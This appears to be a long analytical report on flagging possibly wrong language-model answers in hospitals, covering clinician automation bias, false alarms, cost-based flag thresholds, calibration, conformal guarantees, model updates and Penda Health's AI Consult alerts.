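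Other physicians have been much harder to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who were wrong adopted correct AI advice in only 10% of cases, while those who were right kept their answer against wrong advice in 86%. The AI barely improved their accuracy. A warning would prevent few errors among doctors like these, because they already discount most of the AI's advice. It could help the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study more, though it could also make them reject good advice.

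### Explanations that did not help

Developers often respond to overreliance by showing the reasons for the AI's output, so that doctors can notice when they are bad, but the results have been disappointing. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that predates their work on withheld scores. Clinicians became less accurate when the AI's recommendations were systematically biased, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study that Bokov and colleagues cite, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

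AI explanations may do beginners more harm than good. In a randomised study of 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

An explanation of a wrong answer usually supports that answer, which may be why explanations fail as a safeguard. An error flag gives clinicians a reason to doubt the answer, so in theory flags should work better, but the direct evidence is limited.

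### What a warning changes

Few experiments have shown clinicians error flags on text written by a language model. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a small one with summaries of medical records. Their software put a red flag on any sentence in the summary that the record did not seem to support, and a blue flag on any sentence in the record that seemed important but was missing from the summary. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews in a randomised order, 37 with flags and 38 without. In each review, they had to highlight important content missing from the summary, then edit the summary.

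The main result was a rise in "assisted coverage" of the omissions from 50.4% to 79.0% with flags, while a review still took about 11 minutes. This measure counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software highlighted it, so it would have risen even if the clinicians had ignored every flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without flags.

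The red flags seem to have made no difference, since clinicians edited false sentences about as often with a flag as without one. This may be because the task directed their attention to omissions, or because most red flags were probably false alarms. On the two types of document in the study, about 4% to 6% of summary sentences were false. The software flagged about 14% of all sentences and caught about 86% of the false ones. That implies that roughly 28% of flags were correct for one type and 39% for the other, close to the example monitor's 30%.

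With only three clinicians as readers, the study can't rule out a useful effect. The clinicians also had the full record beside the summary and could check a flagged sentence against it. Most doctors who ask an AI system a question won't have that advantage, and a doctor who sees a flagged cefepime dose, for example, has to find a source.

Other experiments have tested expressions of uncertainty, which are similar to error flags, on the general public rather than clinicians. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), lay people answered medical questions using a search engine built on a language model. Some of its incorrect answers included an expression of doubt, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure") or impersonally. The researchers measured the accuracy of participants' own answers and how much participants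 said they had relied on the system. Zhou and colleagues tested similar wording on trivia questions and recorded whether people accepted the model's answer or looked up the answer themselves.

Lay people and clinicians may react quite differently to the same uncertain wording. A lay person who doubts an answer about drug doses has almost no knowledge to fall back on, while a doctor has some and may trust that knowledge too much. Uncertain wording also usually applies to the whole answer, so readers can't tell which claim to check.

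General information about an AI tool seems to be a weak substitute for a flag on a particular answer. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* reports an experiment in which extra information did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions or how effective they thought the tool was. But their confidence only indirectly indicates whether they would have caught an error.

### Right answers abandoned after a false alarm

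When a flag is false, the doctor may reject a correct answer and do something worse. According to *Black Box Warning*, one study found that erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

Physicians also reject correct answers from language models when no flag is shown. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs from one reasoning model and distrusted 37 correct ones. False flags would increase the number of correct outputs that physicians distrust.

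None of these studies randomised clinicians to receive a false flag on a right answer from a language model. The closest substitute is a set of 50 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study where CORA was right, the physician was initially wrong, and the physician thought no citation supported CORA's answer. Physicians changed to the right answer in 17 of these decisions (34%), compared with 77% when they thought a citation did support it.

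These figures allow a rough estimate of what flags might do at the example hospital. The estimate assumes that a flag affects doctors as much as the apparent lack of a supporting citation affected those physicians, and that without the flag they would treat the answer as supported. It also assumes that they look nothing up and choose between the AI's answer and their own first opinion. The first two rows of the table use the physicians' own accuracy in that study. The third describes doctors further from their own field, whose first opinion is right in only a quarter of cases when the AI is wrong and in half of cases when the AI is right.

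| | Extra right opinions kept against a wrong AI answer, per day | Right AI answers lost, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Present model, flag precision 30% | 12 | 11 |
| Better model, flag precision 7% | 2 | 11 |
| Present model, doctors outside their field | 6 | 20 |

At 30% precision the flags barely break even, and after the switch to a better model they do much more harm than good. The break-even precision is about 28% for physicians like those in the study and about 60% for doctors outside their field. These figures depend on the assumptions behind them and count every error as equally serious. Still, they show that telling doctors to be suspicious is not enough when most flags are false.

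The estimate changes a lot if the doctor looks the answer up. A doctor who checks a falsely flagged cefepime dose in a drug reference will find that it was right and lose only a few minutes. A false flag is dangerous when the doctor assumes the answer is wrong and goes back to their first idea without checking.

### Trust in answers without a flag

Flags can also make clinicians read unflagged answers less carefully, just as people sometimes check less when an alarm seldom misses a failure.

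*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI support in diagnosis, reports that in medical imaging, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Sánchez classes this evidence as weaker than the large trials in which AI support improved detection. The effect may also build up over time. In one before-and-after study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over that period could explain the drop, but doctors who stop practising a search might well become worse at it.

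Bedi and colleagues' study of summaries shows no sign that flags made clinicians stop looking for other omissions. The software flagged 56.7% of the true omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3%, about half of those left unflagged. Without any flags, they also found about half of the omissions. The unflagged omissions may have been easier or harder to find than the rest, and three clinicians in an experiment probably search more carefully than a doctor on a busy ward.

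The harm this kind of trust could do depends on how many errors doctors would have caught anyway. In the worst case, they accept every unflagged answer and, with probability matching, catch only 12 of the 50 errors a day.

Whether 12 is an improvement depends on the comparison. Junior clinicians who would have caught 15.8% of errors unaided start from about 8 a day, so even in this worst case the flags help a little. Physicians like those in Chanda and colleagues' study, who ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, start from about 17. For them the same flags would make things worse. More generally, if doctors trust unflagged answers completely, flags reduce the errors that get through only when

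sensitivity × share of flagged errors that doctors act on > share of errors that doctors catch unaided.

A monitor with low sensitivity may be unable to meet this condition. If it flags 39% of errors, as the cardiology checker was estimated to do, and doctors would have caught 34% on their own, they need to act on at least 87% of the flagged errors to catch as many as they would have without it. The risk is greatest for omissions, which most monitors hardly ever flag.

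### Experience and time pressure

Wrong advice misleads junior clinicians more than senior ones. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to manage 15 invented cases of possible breast cancer. Each case was a written report without images, with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or deliberately wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. Residents in years four and five, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

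The early residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 4 for good estimates and 3 for wrong ones, while the advanced residents' median fell from 5 to 1. A warning might prompt early residents to check the estimates they mildly doubt, but the experiment didn't test this.

Experience protected clinicians less in some other studies. Sánchez also reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from about 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

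In Jabbour and colleagues' study of respiratory failure, wrong AI scores reduced treatment accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. Withholding the wrong scores recovered 13 of the 18 points for the first group but only 2 of the 10 for physicians. This suggests that the least experienced users benefit most when a hospital withholds wrong answers. However, the comparison was exploratory, and missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups.

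Experience can also make clinicians less likely to act on a flag. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct AI alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. Experience in one field also may not carry over to another, and clinicians often ask AI systems about fields other than their own. A senior cardiologist who asks about an antibiotic dose may behave more like an early resident than an expert, so a hospital that warns only its junior staff would miss many of the people who need a warning.

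*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews from 2025 that found automation bias more common when people had to decide quickly, including among highly experienced practitioners. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

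But doctors can make these mistakes even when they have time. Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the flawed advice still misled them. Time may matter more after a flag appears. A doctor on a quiet afternoon can look up the cefepime dose, so a false alarm does little harm and a correct flag is useful. An emergency physician with two minutes may have to choose between the flagged dose and memory, with no way to tell from the warning alone which is safer.

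## Setting the threshold for a flag

When a hospital lowers the threshold for a flag, it catches more wrong answers, but its clinicians also see more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how the benefit of catching an error compares with the harm of a false alarm.

### The rule

Suppose that flagging a wrong answer gains B and flagging a right one costs C, on the same scale. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, a flag gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C. The flag is worth raising when the gain exceeds the cost, which happens when

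p > C / (B + C)

If catching an error is worth ten false alarms, B is 10 and C is 1, so the hospital should flag any answer with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being wrong.

The values of B and C depend on what the flag triggers. If a pharmacist checks the answer, C is mostly six minutes of the pharmacist's time and a delay for the doctor. If the doctor sees a warning, C also includes the chance that the doctor abandons a right answer. A hospital can estimate the ratio of B to C by asking clinicians how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more error. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a similar example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. In that case, a patient should have the procedure when the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

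Two older rules have the same form. One is Chow's rule for when a classifier should refuse to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the penalty for refusing is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the classifier should decide only when its decision is more than 80% likely to be correct. Refusing lowers the penalty by 0.8 when the decision would have been wrong and raises it by 0.2 when the decision would have been right, so B is 0.8, C is 0.2, and C/(B + C) is 0.2.

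Pauker and Kassirer showed that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is the harm of treating a patient without the disease and benefit is the benefit of treating one who has it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of a test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor doesn't treat below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first between them. A hospital could use a monitor's score in the same way, showing the safest answers, sending doubtful ones to a pharmacist and withholding the worst.

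A hospital should account for which errors matter most through the threshold, rather than by telling a language model and letting it decide. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four open models from 2024 whether each of 768 women had a high or low risk of diabetes. The prompt said that a missed case was up to 20 times as costly as a false alarm, or the reverse. The models' hidden states contained good information about risk, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But the answers shifted consistently in the right direction as the stated ratio rose in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. Often a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it described.

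### Three settings compared

The table shows three thresholds for the example hospital, which has 50 wrong answers among 1,000 a day.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Correct flags | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 190 | 95 | 19 |
| Net value if B = 10 and C = 1 | 260 | 305 | 231 |

The middle setting has the highest net value. Moving from strict to middle adds 15 correct flags and 76 false alarms, so about 16% of the extra flags are right, which is above the 9% threshold. Moving from middle to loose adds 5 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so only 5% of the extra flags are right. These extra flags lower the net value, even though 19% of all flags at the loose setting are right.

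Researchers who evaluate medical prediction models usually express the same calculation as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. If t is the threshold probability, then

net benefit = (correct flags − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / all answers

With a threshold of 1 in 11, t/(1 − t) is 0.1, so each false alarm cancels a tenth of a correct flag. The middle setting produces 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms per 1,000 answers, so its net benefit is (40 − 9.5)/1,000, or 0.0305. This is equivalent to catching 30.5 errors per 1,000 answers with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0 for flagging nothing and −0.045 for flagging every answer.

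A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of threshold probabilities, which is useful because nobody knows B and C exactly. For the example monitor, the middle setting is the best of the three whenever a caught error is worth between 5 and 19 false alarms. The strict setting is better below 5, and the loose setting is better above 19. Clinicians who disagree about whether the number is 8 or 15 can still agree on the middle setting.

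### When clinicians ignore some flags

These values assume that someone acts on every flag. In laboratory studies, people tended to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms were right. If clinicians do the same, they act on 19% of the 45 correct flags at the loose setting, which adds about 86. The 190 false alarms still interrupt them, which subtracts 190, so the net value is about −104. The net value falls to 24 at the middle setting and 123 at the strict one, so the strict setting is best.

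This response rule is a simplifying assumption, and hospital clinicians have often responded to alerts far less than it predicts. The table compares the rule with two alternatives.

| How clinicians respond | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| They act on every flag | 260 | 305 | 231 |
| They act as often as flags are right | −104 | 24 | 123 |
| The same, but a false alarm they ignore costs nothing | 50 | 90 | 131 |
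| They act on half of all flags at any setting | 35 | 105 | 106 |

If clinicians act on a fixed share of flags, the middle setting is better than the strict one only when that share is above about 51%. Below about 8%, even the strict setting does more harm than good. In that case, the hospital should change how clinicians respond to flags, because none of these thresholds will fix the problem.

The best threshold depends on who receives the flag. A pharmacist whose job is to check every flag can work with a middle setting, while warnings to busy doctors probably need a stricter one. A hospital can use both settings with the same monitor. It won't know how often doctors act on warnings until they start receiving them, so it may have to adjust the threshold after launch, as Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, did with its AI alerts.

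### Why the score must be calibrated

The rule compares the threshold with a probability, but many monitors' scores are not accurate probabilities. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the answers that score 30% are wrong. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Training data are a common cause of poor calibration. Mishra and colleagues, for example, trained their probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A score of 50% can be accurate on such a set, but at the example hospital, where 5% of answers are wrong, the same evidence means only a 5% chance of error. If the example monitor had been trained on a balanced set and the hospital flagged every score above 9%, it would flag about half of all right answers. Converting the score to odds and multiplying by 0.05/0.95 corrects this. A true probability of 9% then corresponds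 to a score of about 66%.

The confidence that language models report is often a poor guide to their accuracy too. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models on eight data sets. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

A hospital can calibrate the monitor with data from the silent run. It groups the reviewed answers by score and works out what share of each group was wrong, correcting for any oversampling of flagged answers. It then uses that share as the probability of error for answers with similar scores. The estimates need to be accurate mainly near the threshold. If the hospital flags everything above 9%, an answer warrants a flag whether its true probability of error is 40% or 60%.

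If the hospital has reviewed only a few errors, it may do better to compare net value at several cutoffs, as in the three-setting table, than to estimate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes a similar approach, choosing cutoffs by total cost because exact probabilities are unavailable in practice. A cutoff chosen this way still depends on the base error rate, so it can become wrong when the mix of questions changes.

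### Thresholds that vary with the harm

A cefepime overdose and a wrong publication date should have different thresholds. Chow's rule allows this because the penalty for refusing can vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. The table shows the formula's results for errors of different severity when the penalty for a false alarm is 1. It assumes that 5% of answers in each class are wrong and that the scores follow the two bell curves used earlier for this monitor.

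| Gain from flagging the error | Flag if the chance of error is above | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 78% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 97% | 39% |

At the cautious threshold in the last row, clinicians would see flags on two in five correct answers about dangerous drugs. If those questions make up 5% of the total, that is about 19 false alarms a day, which a pharmacist could manage, but if they make up half, it is about 185.

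To use such thresholds, the software has to estimate harm automatically. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a score based on risky language in medical advice. A program searches each answer for phrases such as instructions to stop a drug, doses, advice not to seek care, and names of high-risk drugs like insulin. Doshi assigned each phrase a weight by hand, and the program divides the sum of the weights by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the answer.

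The score measures how much harm the advice could do if it is wrong, not whether it is wrong, so it could complement an error monitor. But Doshi intends it for comparing models, not as a threshold for use with patients. The weights only rank phrases by severity, so a phrase with twice the weight isn't necessarily twice as harmful, and a hospital can't use the weights directly as B. The tests used 200 invented patient questions and small, old models that almost never stated a dose. Like most monitors, the score can't detect omissions.

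A hospital could instead set the threshold by type of question, for example a low one for every question about drug doses in kidney failure, whatever the answer says. Clinicians would then estimate B for each type. The severity ratings that Wu and colleagues collected from physicians are a better starting point than a list of phrases, although a scale from 1 to 9 also only ranks severity.

*UtilityBench* (2026) assigns a separate error cost to each question. One question, with an error cost of 14.56, asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with tremors in both hands but gives no diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol, while Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer. If a right answer were worth 1 on the same scale, declining would be better once the chance of error exceeded about 6%.

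C, the harm from withholding a right answer, is greater when the patient needs treatment within minutes, and this raises the threshold. For a question about a dangerous drug in an emergency, B and C are both high, so the hospital can't set its threshold from the severity of the error alone.

### Limits on the number of flags

Some hospitals will start from the number of flags their staff can handle. Suppose the pharmacists can spare six hours a day, enough for 60 checks of six minutes each. The 60 highest-scoring answers at the example hospital would include about 30 errors and 30 correct answers. The net value would be about 270, compared with 305 at the middle setting.

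A limit therefore implies a value for B. In this case, an answer just below the cutoff has about a 22% chance of being wrong, so leaving it unflagged makes sense only if a caught error is worth no more than about 3.5 false alarms. If the hospital's clinicians said a caught error is worth ten, the calculation supports adding pharmacist time.

A limit on how many answers can be withheld may also make a safety target impossible to meet. Kotte shows that if μ is the base error rate and α is the highest acceptable error rate among the answers shown, even a perfect monitor must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. To reduce the error rate from 5% to 1%, a perfect monitor would withhold about 40 of 1,000 answers, and the example monitor would withhold about 160. If the example monitor could withhold only 60, about 2% of the answers shown would still be wrong.

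The hospital can enforce the limit with a fixed threshold that gives an average of 60 flags a day. Even with a steady flow of questions, random variation will produce about 45 to 75 on most days. If the software instead stops flagging after the sixtieth, errors late in the day will go unflagged. If it ranks each day's answers and flags the top 60, the total stays at 60 even when an update doubles the number of errors, so staff can't use the count to detect the change.

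### How conformal methods choose a threshold

A hospital may want a promise about missed errors that doesn't rely on bell curves or guesses about cost. Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate on similar future cases stays below a target. Bedi and colleagues used one to place the red flags in their study of medical summaries. The same procedure for answers, with a target that at most 1% of all answers are both wrong and unflagged, would be:

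1. Draw a random sample of n answers, have experts judge them, and keep the monitor's score for each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers in the sample that it would leave unflagged. Call this number k.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 1%.

With 400 answers, k can be at most 3. About 20 of the answers will be wrong, so the threshold has to catch about 17. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is a missed error. With fewer than 99 answers, the condition fails even when k is 0, and the hospital would have to flag every answer.

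The guarantee is that the next answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong and unflagged, provided it comes from the same source as the sample. This holds even with a poor monitor, but a poor monitor can meet the target only by flagging more. When Bedi and colleagues used a small open model to score sentences, the model met the target on two types of document by flagging every sentence.

This 1% is an average over all the samples the hospital might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can give a threshold that misses too many errors. A related method called Learn-then-Test addresses this by calculating, for each candidate threshold, how likely the observed number of errors would be if the true error rate were above the target. For example, if reviewers find 12 errors in 1,000 unflagged answers, the chance of finding so few at a true rate of 2% is about 4%, so the hospital can be 95% confident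 that the rate is below 2%. Reviewing 1,000 answers would take about 100 hours. Testing several thresholds requires stronger evidence for each.

Thresholds chosen less formally often let through too many errors. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested confidence measures on questions about medical images, aiming for an error rate of at most 20% among accepted answers. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 exceeded that limit in 12 of 28 cases. Choosing the threshold that just met the limit on the labelled questions exceeded it in 14 of 36, and thresholds chosen with Learn-then-Test exceeded it in 1 of 20. However, none of the methods could certify any threshold for a 5% limit, which is still a high error rate for medical answers.

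Khanmohammadi and colleagues also show how related answers can produce a false guarantee. Five models answered each question, and they tended to make errors on the same questions. With one measure, treating the five answers as independent appeared to certify 26.9% of answers, but the guarantee failed on new questions. Counting each question once certified 6.0%. The same problem arises when a doctor asks follow-up questions about one patient, so a hospital should sample and count whole conversations.

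The guarantee also depends on how accurate the labels are. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label errors and the smaller GPT-5-mini to score sentences. When they simulated labels that miss the same errors as the scores, the share of documents with an unflagged error rose to 27% on one set of hospital discharge summaries, against a target of 15%. Using clinicians' labels avoids mistakes shared by the two models, but clinicians may disagree about what counts as an error.

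Conformal methods can limit the harm from errors instead of the number of errors. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) uses one threshold to keep the average severity of mistakes in lists of recommended drugs below a target. It measures severity by how far apart two drugs are in a standard classification. That distance is easy to compute, but it would not reflect dosing errors, such as recommending the right drug at three times the right dose.

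### When the guarantee lapses

All these guarantees depend on future answers resembling the sample. If the hospital calibrates on questions from its general wards and then opens the system to the emergency department, the 1% no longer applies.

A threshold set on one data set can perform much worse on another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied a conformal method, meant to include the correct result 90% of the time, to models that predict chronic kidney disease. On a different patient population, it did so only 22% to 25% of the time. Some models still gave a single definite result for nearly every patient, so nothing in the output would have alerted a doctor to the problem. For language models, Kotte took thresholds set on one data set and applied them to another where the base error rate exceeded the target, and 14 of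 16 missed the target.

A change in how the supplier runs the model can have the same effect, even if the questions and model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models, changing only temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On a hard set of exam questions, the method included the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When they differed, it did so 64% of the time on average and 51% in the worst combination. The effect was smaller on easier tasks, and its size could not be predicted from the settings alone.

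If a hospital knows which settings its supplier might use, it can calibrate a threshold for each and keep the most cautious one. This restored the target in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, but the method had to include more possible answers. A monitor would similarly have to raise more flags. If the supplier changes settings without notice, the guarantee no longer applies to the system the hospital is using.

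### One threshold or several

A guarantee for all answers together can hold even when the monitor performs poorly for one group. Suppose 5% of questions concern children, and the monitor misses errors in 4.8% of those answers but in only 0.8% of answers about adults. The overall rate is 1.0%, which meets the target, although the rate for children is six times the rate for adults.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that separate thresholds can also be necessary to get any guarantee. Its system asked a small model the same exam question eight times. On 59% of questions from one medical exam, all eight answers agreed from the start, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero whenever the answers are unanimous, so it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones. The researchers therefore checked whether the eight explanations supported one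 another, and whether the model kept its answer after reading evidence against it. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

Learn-then-Test could not certify a single threshold for all questions at any target error rate from 5% to 20%. With a separate threshold for questions with unanimous answers and a target error rate of 15%, the system could answer 55% of those questions, and 9% of the answers it gave were wrong. When two medical exams were combined, Learn-then-Test again certified no threshold, because the exams' unanimous answers had different error rates. These results come from multiple-choice questions and models with 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about written answers from current products.

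Setting a separate threshold for each specialty requires reviewed answers from each one. Judging 600 answers in each of 11 specialties, at six minutes per answer, would take reviewers 660 hours. Even then, a small specialty may never produce enough errors to set a reliable threshold. A sensible compromise is to start with one threshold per class of harm, check sensitivity and precision in each large specialty and patient group, and set separate thresholds only for those that clearly differ.

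If the score were well calibrated in every group, a single probability threshold would be enough, though it might correspond to a different raw score in each group. No threshold will help where the monitor can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In speech-language pathology, semantic entropy was no better than guessing and GPT-4.1 was usually wrong. A 9% threshold would flag every answer there, so the hospital should not offer that model's answers in the specialty.

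Using the same threshold for every patient group also doesn't protect them equally. If the monitor is worse at telling wrong answers from right ones when the patient is a child, the same probability threshold will usually catch a smaller share of the errors in those answers. Catching the same share would mean more false alarms, and someone at the hospital has to decide whether to accept them.

### Resetting the threshold after an update

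A better model can make an old threshold harmful. After the example hospital switches to a model with a 1% error rate, the middle setting produces 8 correct flags and 99 false alarms, for a net value of −19. The strict setting produces 5 correct flags and about 20 false alarms, for a net value of 30. The rule is still to flag answers with a probability of error above 9%, but an answer now needs a higher raw score to reach that probability.

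An update can also introduce new errors while lowering the total number of errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of several open models. On one set of basic programming problems, each new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved. No single signal predicted such failures across all the tasks and updates, so a hospital can't rely on the monitor to find them.

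Updates to the monitor matter as much, because a new version may score the same answers differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three models used as graders. One new version was mainly more lenient, which recalibration can correct. If the order of the scores changes, recalibration can't restore it, and the user has to score everything again. A third problem appeared in Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. Raising a monitor's threshold from just below that score to just above it would take the monitor from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 gradings before switching, in which both versions repeatedly score a few dozen known examples, to find out which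 problem has occurred. The examples should come from the hospital's own questions, because these failures can depend on the material being graded. Mistral-Small 3.2 still graded computer code reasonably well.

A hospital can keep a fixed set of questions and run it after every change to the answering model, the monitor, the search or the settings. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes, for instance from shown to withheld. This quickly reveals changes that a supplier didn't announce. But if the cefepime answer goes from 2,000 to 6,000 mg and the software shows it unflagged both times, the outcome is the same, so this measure misses the change. Clinicians therefore also need to compare the answers themselves, at least for dangerous drugs.

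Between updates, a change in the number of flags is a warning sign that takes no extra work to collect. At the middle setting, the example hospital expects about 945 flags a week, and chance alone would seldom move the total outside 890 to 1,000. A total outside that range means that the questions, the answers or the scores have shifted. A stable total is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in errors and a fall in sensitivity can cancel out.

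When the hospital controls the date of an update, it should keep the old version in use while the new one runs silently, then switch the model and the threshold together. If the supplier updates without notice, the hospital won't have measured how the old threshold performs with the new version. It should stop automatic corrections, which can make right answers wrong, and review a new sample before relying on the flags again.

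## Designing the warning and its timing

A flag can reach a doctor as a pop-up that blocks the screen, a small icon, or a sentence beside the doubtful dose. It can arrive before the doctor has read the answer or after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. The best-documented evidence on the form and timing of flags comes from AI Consult, a language-model tool that Penda Health runs in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It flags possible mistakes in clinicians' own notes and decisions, so its results apply only partly to flags on AI answers.

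### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The first version of the tool, launched in February 2024, gave clinicians feedback only when they clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

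The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
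- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The red alert is interruptive, and the yellow one is passive. The clinician can leave the decision unchanged even after a red alert.

### What went wrong in testing

Penda first ran the check only when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician leaves each field. This was still too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

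The new timing could also cause repeated alerts. A red alert about the patient's history might appear while the clinician was typing in the next field. Clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving that field, so the software checked the half-written notes and found them incomplete. That could produce another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Engineers fixed this by no longer running the check when a clinician acknowledged an alert.

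Red alerts also appeared too often for missing details in the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have made notes much longer than Penda's clinicians normally write, so Penda relaxed the standard. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, which clinicians need to choose tests and make a diagnosis. That rule still needed an exception because, as OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports, the tool raised alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure.

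Penda set these thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of red, yellow and green cases. The instructions and examples are quick to change, but they don't give a probability that a hospital could compare with a cutoff.

The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited after each field in case an alert was coming. Slow responses also kept them waiting. Responses slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and Penda's engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

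### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran the same checks without showing the results. The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. Errors were probably much more common in these visits than they are in AI answers, so an alert was more likely to be right.

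Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which any part of the notes was flagged red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the software flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that passed its checks, since their notes became longer. The physicians judged only the notes, so better record-keeping could account for some of the measured improvement in care.

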